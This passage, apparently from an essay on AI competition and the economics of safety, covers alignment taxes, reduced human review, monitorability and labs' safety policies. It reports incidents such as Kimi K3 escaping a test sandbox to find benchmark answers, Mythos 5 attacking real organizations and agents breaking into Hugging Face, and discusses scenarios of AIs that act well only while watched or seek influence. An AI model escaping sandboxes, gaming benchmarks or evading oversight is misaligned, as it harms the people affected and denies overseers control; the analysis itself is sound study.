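When *g* is 0.5, joint pacing is possible only if both firms estimate the hazard at 0.5 or higher. Suppose one firm estimates it at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The second firm prefers to race even if it is certain the first will pace. The first firm knows its rival will race and, because its own estimate is below 1, does better by racing too. Raising the first firm's estimate slightly would not change this outcome. Persuading the second firm that the hazard is at least 0.5 would make pacing possible, so evidence of danger may do the most good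 when it convinces the least concerned developer.

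## The alignment tax: what safety costs a developer

Even a developer that sees little danger in its systems will correct their faults if it has to give up little enough to do so. The number of corrections developers make during a race therefore depends partly on how much they must give up for each one.

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps a better than one-in-four chance of success. Given the same ideas and computing power, he expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. It would spend some of the extra time finding out what had gone wrong, while the reckless project would try patches until the system ran again. Yudkowsky's evidence came from other fields, such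 as NASA software that had almost no bugs but cost 100 times as much per line, so the 50% figure is a guess about AI.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. According to EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano thought people could deal with the tax either by getting developers to pay it or by reducing it through AI methods that are easier to align.

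Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using people's ratings.

| Part of the tax | What the developer loses | OpenAI's early experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Ability, compared with the unaligned model | Lower scores in question answering and translation, most of which OpenAI recovered by mixing in some of the original training data |
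| Development | Researchers' time, computing power, payments for human feedback | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Months between the first trained model and a sufficiently aligned one | About nine months for GPT-3, later about three |

Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to try every task twice to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike gives 40%, but that counts the first attempt as an extra one).

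A slow takeoff ought to make one part of the alignment tax, delay, easier to bear. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* describes training AIs to have human values as probably slow to get right, but fairly cheap and with very little loss of performance. That approach would suit a world that changes slowly enough to wait for it. But a developer can wait without losing its lead only if its rivals are far enough behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot published it in November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Taking three extra months for alignment would have erased that lead, even in a takeoff lasting ten years.

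### When a developer will pay

A developer that cares only about profit will choose an aligned system if

*t* < *b* + *l* + *r*

Here *t* is the tax per customer, *b* is the extra buyers will pay for alignment, *l* is the expected legal cost alignment avoids, and *r* is the expected loss of business it avoids.

Competition can change whether the aligned or unaligned version of an AI is more profitable, even if the alignment tax stays the same. Suppose customers will pay up to $100 a year for an AI service that costs $60 per customer to run unaligned and $70 aligned. Customers can't tell the two versions apart, so *b* is zero, and no law applies. Each year the unaligned version has a 30% chance of causing a scandal that costs the developer a year's profit.

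A monopolist that charges $100 makes $40 per customer with the unaligned system, but scandals have an expected cost of $12 per customer, which leaves $28. It makes $30 with the aligned system, so it pays the alignment tax.

Now a rival offers an unaligned service for $69. The aligned developer can't match that price without losing money, and its customers see no reason to pay more. The rival makes $9 per customer, or $6.30 after allowing for scandals. The rival has so little profit to lose that scandals hardly deter it. The tax is still $10, but competition has removed the profit that would have covered it and reduced the benefit of paying it from $12 to $2.70.

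The law could stop the undercutting by adding $10 per customer to the rival's expected costs. If the chance of a scandal is 30%, courts would have to award about $33 per customer when one happens, or about $67 if victims could prove who was responsible only half the time.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies selling access to language models, because customers can easily switch. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and its less restricted competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became more widely used. But Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

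Customers today may be less sensitive to price than that. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot launched its model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, although the two scored about the same in Moonshot's tests. If Anthropic can charge twice as much for a model with similar scores, it probably has some room to pay for safety. But its customers may be paying for quality that the tests miss, in which case it has less room than the prices suggest.

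### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers define the alignment tax differently. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only losses. Averaging results under the second definition would overstate the tax, because improvements would count as zero.

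Much of the recent research is on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that safety training can disturb this reasoning, and a finding by Li and colleagues that training a model on examples of reasoning can severely damage its safety. A developer may therefore have to repeat safety training after each round of capability training, and risk disturbing the model's reasoning each time.

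The size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the training method. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) tests a form of safety training that tries to avoid changes that would affect the model's other abilities. Most scores for general ability fell by less than 1%, and the largest drop was 2.67%. Most of the other methods in the comparison reduced mathematics and coding performance much more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to a model's ordinary training data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. Developers could do this without new algorithms, which makes them more likely to adopt it.

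Tests of mathematics and coding miss some of the alignment tax, however. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how often models refused questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, and the paper calls the difference of 11.5 percentage points a safety tax. A model's size didn't predict its tax, but in two families of models the tax rose with each further stage of training. Developers may have wanted some of these refusals, so not all of the difference is necessarily a loss.

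The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must make a model less useful. That seems right for the faults that current training addresses. But these figures leave out delay and researchers' time, and they mostly concern how models answer questions. They don't show what it would take to make sure that a much stronger system has no hidden aims, since nobody yet knows how.

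### The cost of readable reasoning

People and other AI systems can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which helps them notice and explain faults. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that overseers would see much less if models reasoned in a "latent space", using internal numbers instead of words.

Readable reasoning carries no alignment tax for a developer as long as it works as well as the alternatives. If a rival gets better results from reasoning that nobody can read, the tax becomes the difference in performance between the two. One competitor's discovery could therefore suddenly raise the tax for every other developer.

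The evidence on the present alignment tax comes mostly from small models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that a model's capability was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much its reasoning revealed. Mathematical ability and the readability of mathematical reasoning improved together in one model but moved in opposite directions in another. One version with very readable reasoning, however, lost a lot of performance. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes a different way to keep AI open to inspection, by confining dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model, and estimates that similar approaches reduce performance by only a few percentage points.

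Developers may be giving up readability anyway. UK AISI has tracked the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. This could be because developers find readability too expensive, or because nobody checked how other training changes affected it, which would be much cheaper to fix.

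### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot measured the effect of one safety precaution unusually directly, by testing its model with and without it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had become steadily better at hacking as training continued, which Moonshot traced to security material in its general data and security tasks in its later training. The company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then gave each version three attempts at each of a set of tasks that involved exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the security material and tasks succeeded on 90.5% of the tests, and the released version, trained without them, succeeded on 81%.

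The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. This is a loss for people who use the model to find flaws in their own software, but it doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the released model scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On December 3, Moonshot's model led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison with 337 points, ahead of the best American one, Amazon Ergo, with 323. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. These are the filtered model's scores, so they don't show whether an unfiltered one would have done better.

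The alignment tax may have been low partly because Moonshot's filtering didn't add much safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the hacking tasks, so the filtered model is still far better at hacking. Attackers could also use V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. Moonshot's precaution would have protected people more if DeepSeek had taken it too.

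Moonshot's standard also depends on its competitors. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. Whenever a closed model gets better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open one and still meet this standard. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch, so the company may also have had legal reasons for its caution.

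Removing a model's hacking skills limits the damage it can do if its aims are bad, but doesn't improve those aims. This is a present concern, since Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. An open-weight developer also has to accept this alignment tax before release, because it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Safety that customers pay for

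Part of the tax is negative, because alignment also makes products more useful. People on average preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion, so alignment mattered more to them than making the model over 100 times larger. Moonshot also advertised that its new model made false claims 8.3% of the time on a difficult test, down from 23.4% for Kimi K3.

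Carlsmith argues, using an example of Garfinkel's, that developers who couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right aims would have trouble selling them at all, rather than selling large numbers that kill people's cats. Failures after a sale can also be very expensive. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

This is a good reason to expect competition to speed up some corrections, but only of faults that customers notice and mind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came first among open-weight models in the Agent Arena ranking. According to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), its place was based on signs such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 sessions with real users. A model would fall in this ranking for ignoring instructions,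 but not for secretly copying its users' passwords, unless somebody caught it.

Customers may not mind a fault that harms only other people, such as skill at hacking. They also cannot reward a company for removing a fault so rare that they never encounter it. A system that hid its aims would appeal to buyers as much as an aligned one, and if it also cost less to make, competition would favour it.

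### Why drug companies keep their standards up

Patients often can't tell whether a drug is safe either, so they depend on the regulation and liability that Carlsmith credits with keeping drug companies careful.

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration accepts evidence from clinical trials that it is safe and effective. The trials are slow and expensive, but every competitor has to run them, so nobody can undercut a careful company by skipping them. Patents keep copies off the market for years while the company earns back the cost. The equivalent in the earlier example would be banning the $69 service and letting the aligned developer charge more than $70.

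Liability gives drug companies another reason to look for harms that the trials missed. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

AI developers could face testing rules like those for drugs, but the rules might not work as well. An AI system might behave better during a test than after release, which a drug can't do. Drug researchers can also compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and courts will still be there to award damages even if the drug turns out to be terrible. A drug company can accept years of trials because it will sell the same product for a decade or more, whereas an AI developer may lose its lead in 64 days. And regulators can keep a drug out of pharmacies more easily than they can stop people from downloading a foreign model. Compulsory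 testing would still help with faults that tests can find, as long as it applied to all the important competitors.

### Large firms and small ones

In some ways, large firms should find the tax easier to pay. Leike points out that most of the cost of developing alignment methods doesn't depend on the size of the model. A $50 million safety programme would add 50% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 5% to the cost of a $1 billion one. A large firm also has more to lose from a scandal or a lawsuit, while a small one might go bankrupt before paying its victims.

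Shareholders may push the other way. The founder of a small private company can decide to give up 10% of its income for safety, but the managers of a trillion-dollar company would probably need a lot of public pressure to do the same, since people who are careless with 10% of a budget rarely get those jobs. Slow takeoff could strengthen this effect, because it gives developers years to build large businesses on AI before the most dangerous systems arrive, and gives investors time to replace managers who pass up profits. But it also leaves time for small accidents to frighten those investors, or for one company to build a large enough lead that it can be cautious without being overtaken.

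Large firms can probably bear some parts of the alignment tax more easily than small firms can. They can spread the cost of safety teams and testing over many customers, so they should pay for these more readily. They have no such advantage with delays and weaker products, which reduce sales in proportion to a firm's size.

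## Economic pressure to hand decisions to AI

Businesses that use AI also pay for safety, mostly in wages for the people who check its work. They save money by delegating, which means handing a decision or task to an AI system with less human checking than before. But checking is one of the main ways people discover that a system is misaligned. Even if AI developers stopped racing each other, competition among their customers could leave people with fewer chances to notice and undo mistakes.

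An AI system could start doing a job more cheaply than people can, with people at first checking everything it does. Because it works much faster than they can read, checking would become the slowest and most expensive part of the job. Companies that checked less could charge lower prices or deliver sooner, and their competitors would have to follow or lose customers. After some years, few people would remember how to do the job without AI, and nobody would have kept up the procedures for doing so. Switching the system off would then mean stopping the work altogether.

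Code review is already a bottleneck at many software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. AI agents made programmers more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over into the firms' output, because reviews of new code took longer and more changes needed revision. These firms were evidently still reviewing code, but the delays gave them a reason to review less.

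### What a company saves by checking less

In an example with invented numbers, two insurance companies use the same AI to settle 10,000 claims a month each. The AI costs $1 per claim and gets 1% of claims wrong. A human review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the company $200. One company reviews every claim and the other reviews a random 5%.

| Each month | Reviews every claim | Reviews 5% of claims |
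| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the AI | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 20 | 96 |
| Cost of those decisions | $4,000 | $19,200 |
| Total cost per claim | $11.40 | $3.42 |

A review pays for itself only if

*r* < *p* × *d* × *L*

where *r* is the cost of the review, *p* is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, and *L* is what the company would otherwise lose. Here a $10 review saves only $1.60 on average. A better AI makes reviewing even less worthwhile: if it got 0.1% of claims wrong, a review would save 16 cents.

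Cutting reviews would save a monopolist just as much as a company with competitors, so the temptation exists even without competition. But a monopolist that wanted to keep reviews could afford to. If a competitor that has cut reviews charges $5 per claim, a company that keeps them loses $6.40 on every claim it settles at that price.

Suppose an update to the AI adds a new fault that affects one claim in 2,000, and people recognize the pattern after catching three cases. The first company catches four a month on average, so it needs about three weeks. The second catches one every five months, so it needs 15 months, and by then the AI will have made about 75 of these mistakes. The second company takes 20 times as long to notice the problem, and noticing is only the first step in correcting it.

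The difference would be largest for mistakes that nobody has a reason to report, such as payments to people who weren't entitled to them, and smaller for mistakes that customers complain about, such as wrongly refused claims.

The second company may also find it harder to act on what it learns. It has needed few claims staff for over a year, and customers might not wait while it hires and trains new ones. It therefore has a strong reason to patch the AI and keep it running, even if nobody is sure what caused the fault.

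### How carefully people check AI agents

Checking everything also helps less if the people doing it aren't paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve.

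To measure this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent without telling them what it was studying. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the insurance reviewers were this inattentive, having them review every claim would catch no more mistakes than carefully reviewing 17% of claims.

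An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so human approval would have added very little. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says team and enterprise users who adopted the check complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic made the check the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In this case, replacing human review with an automated check seems to have made the work both faster and safer.

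An automated check is also easier to correct than thousands of inattentive people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic attacks that got past Anthropic's automated check, and Anthropic strengthened it. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. One update can deliver such a fix to every user. But an undiscovered blind spot also affects every user, whereas human reviewers don't all miss the same things.

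People still supervise agents to some extent. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. However, experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer actions in advance and step in when something looks wrong.

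That approach works only if people can see the problem in time to stop it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones (such as finding unknown security flaws), where mistakes are likely to be hardest to spot.

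### AI-written code at the laboratories

AI companies have delegated much of their own programming to AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

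These percentages depend on what people count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%, estimating that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged code, or closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Nolan 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the figure for May. Still, the increase since early 2025 is far too large for differences in counting to explain.

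A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that people have stopped checking it. But Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, so if they spent the same total time on reviews as before, each line would get an eighth as much. AI now does some of the reviewing too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of the program.

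Large programs were often too big for one person to understand even when people wrote all the code, but each part usually had an author who could explain it. If Claude misbehaved in a way that affected both the code it wrote and its reviews of that code, engineers would have to understand the program well enough to find the damage without Claude's help. Nobody has measured how quickly engineers are losing that ability, so the decay of skills is the least certain step in the argument. By September, Anthropic was also saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

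### Why people might not switch it off

Carlsmith's story of chimpanzees cleverer than people suggests that a system can be hard to give up even before anyone depends on it. During a pandemic, for example, people would badly want the vaccine that the chimpanzees could design. Carlsmith thinks the benefits would be so large that people might keep using the chimpanzees even if they strongly suspected them of being willing to seize power in some circumstances.

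Competition could also affect which AI systems people use. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which companies check their AIs carefully at first but stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. An AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" then has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it makes more money and other companies copy it. The most successful AIs also become part of power grids and financial systems, where switching them off would do a lot of damage.

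Hendrycks is right that a long record without corrections can mislead people. If reviewers caught every mistake, 3,000 checks in a row that found no mistakes would make an error rate above 0.1% unlikely. If they caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the same record would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.7%. The record would be even weaker evidence about an AI that behaved worse when nobody was checking. But if courts and customers punish companies whose AIs break the law, and catch them often enough, lawful AIs will make more money and selection will favour them.

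People can lose control of an AI even if it never breaks the law or resists being switched off. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines companies automating their management, and then their engineering, because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow, and sell people such cheap goods that it is hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive.

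Critch retells the story with engineering automated first, and again with banks that automate to keep up, to argue that competition can lead to the same ending whichever company or AI takes each step. If one company brings back human managers, its rivals take its customers. In one version, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The stories aren't evidence that this is likely, but they illustrate why repairing one AI or reforming one company might not be enough. Critch suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself.

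Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, is more concerned with whether people would notice mistakes. AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so a police force might use it to reduce reported crime and end up suppressing complaints. At first people can correct this by choosing better measures. As the systems get more complicated, people need AI to choose the measures too, and they may never all agree at any one time that things have gone wrong.

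Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which some AIs seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that helps them get it. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a series of failures that people can't reverse. Reducing this dependence in advance would be very expensive, and people may not do it without a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting. Christiano thinks faster AI progress makes all this worse, but he is worried even if that progress takes several years.

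*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, people lose much of their power to correct these institutions, for example by going on strike. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so people could start losing those skills before AI is good enough to take over.

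These accounts imply different remedies. Reliably aligning AI systems would prevent the sudden failure Christiano describes, but Kulveit and colleagues say it wouldn't be enough to prevent the one they describe. In Hendrycks's account, it would help only if aligned systems could compete with unaligned ones.

### Slow adoption and demanding buyers

Some of Anthropic's data supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that organizations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a sample of about a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 73% had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. People also gave the agents less independence than the agents could have handled.

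But slow adoption helps only while it lasts. If companies are using much less of AI's ability than they could, a price war might lead them to relax their controls quickly, without any new advance in AI. Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew steadily between model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Even a hospital that would never let AI make its medical decisions may run software that AI wrote.

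Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include every feedback that makes things worse but omit those that would slow the process. People who lose work or influence to AI might organize against it, and governments might respond. That seems likely and could preserve many jobs and fallback procedures, but it wouldn't necessarily make mistakes easier to find. For example, if a law required a person to approve every AI decision, many reviewers could still approve 97% of them.

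Buyers also want AI to be reliable. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are in wide use, perhaps even too safe, meaning they could have replaced worse human drivers earlier. Because of this demand, developers fix many obvious faults before buyers delegate decisions to a system, but buyers also stop checking for rare and hidden faults because the system has a good record.

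Continued spot checks would help find those remaining faults, but a company that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. If one insurer discovers a fault in an AI that 20 insurers use, all 20 can avoid it. If each of them carefully reviewed 5% of its claims and told the others what it found, together they would catch four cases of the new fault a month, as many as the company that reviewed everything. They would recognize the pattern in about three weeks instead of 15 months. Each would still pay only $5,000 a month for reviews, but all would have to be willing to tell competitors about their mistakes.

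## What AI companies did under competition, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first policy in which an AI company set out what it would do if its models became capable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic, so rivals do sometimes copy each other's precautions. But the policies were voluntary, and the companies had to decide whether to keep to them while competing for customers and investors.

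It is hard to know whether competition caused any particular decision, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without rivals. Companies sometimes cite competition as the reason in their own documents, which helps, but they may be blaming rivals for something they wanted to do anyway.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but testers of newer models sometimes got less than a week. One tester called this reckless. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* attributes the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

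A company without rivals might also have shortened its tests. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did, and automated testing can cover far more questions in a day than people can.

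But people can't speed up every test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If competition leads companies to release models more often, people will find more of a model's faults only after its successor is in use, even if companies don't cut any tests.

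### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The 2025 update also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would then have to meet three conditions:

- It judges that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
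- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which could let the most careless company set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stop 40%. If the overall risk hardly changed, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 40%, and so could any other careful company with the same clause.

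The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for misalignment. If terrorists can already get help from one model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. But if one company's misaligned AI escapes, that doesn't make it safer for a second company to let its own AI escape. OpenAI's framework covers both dangers, and the clause doesn't distinguish between them.

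Competition is the reason for this clause, since it applies only when a rival behaves badly. OpenAI may never use it. If it did, it would damage the last step of the correction cycle, in which everyone adopts a fix, because the careful company would move towards the careless one's standard instead of the other way round.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, describe the main changes:

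| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks above an acceptable level | Anthropic would pause training and release | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting advanced models from theft by states | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would have to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | No such requirement |
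| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Plans for later safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A published "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports must cover models that only its own staff use, if those models pose significant extra risks. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

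Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic made the change because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

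Some of Anthropic's other reasons would have applied to a company with no rivals. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one of the danger thresholds in the old policy. Some of the security it might eventually have needed wasn't possible for any company, according to a report it cites from the research organization RAND. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But a monopolist could have waited until it solved these problems.

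People disagree about how much the change matters. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote had long allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They think being honest about this is better than leaving a promise in place that the company wouldn't follow. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That loss of trust could do harm beyond Anthropic, because companies that don't believe each other are unlikely to hold back together.

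The old promise would have mattered most after someone had noticed a danger and Anthropic had to decide whether to stop and fix it. The new reports should help outsiders notice dangers sooner, but the company could report an unacceptably high risk and still release the model.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that they won't cause a catastrophe. If every competitor with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8 and kept its appendix of commitments about competitors, but none of those commitments requires a delay in a close race in which even one competitor is careless. If all the careful companies had this policy, one careless rival in a close race would free them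 all from the promise.

Another of these commitments could help fixes spread. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

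Competition gave Anthropic a reason to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April, so its decision to restrict access is evidence that companies sometimes resist the pressure. But Anthropic may have lost little by waiting. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If rivals were even half that far behind, Anthropic could wait two months without losing its lead. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a larger lead takes more care. The announcement was also good publicity, as OpenAI implied when it complained about "fear-based marketing."

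Anthropic's reasons for releasing a similar model in June are less clear. The company may have worried that a rival would release one first, or it may have finished the new safeguards.

The delay gave other organizations time to correct their software but did less to correct Anthropic's models. Mythos 5, which also came out in June, attacked real people and organizations during the British government's exercise in July. Anthropic had delayed the release to prevent misuse by people, and those two months of caution didn't reveal how far the model would go by itself.

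### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI held back at an earlier stage, during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, confirms that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company made the announcement.

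OpenAI gave two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, one of its next models, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework therefore seems to have had some influence on what OpenAI did, even though nobody outside the company could enforce it.

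OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and to extend its monitoring, which had missed some of the runs in which models used tools. It says this work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so a developer that monitors everything can run about 17% less of that activity than a rival with the same computing power that monitors nothing.

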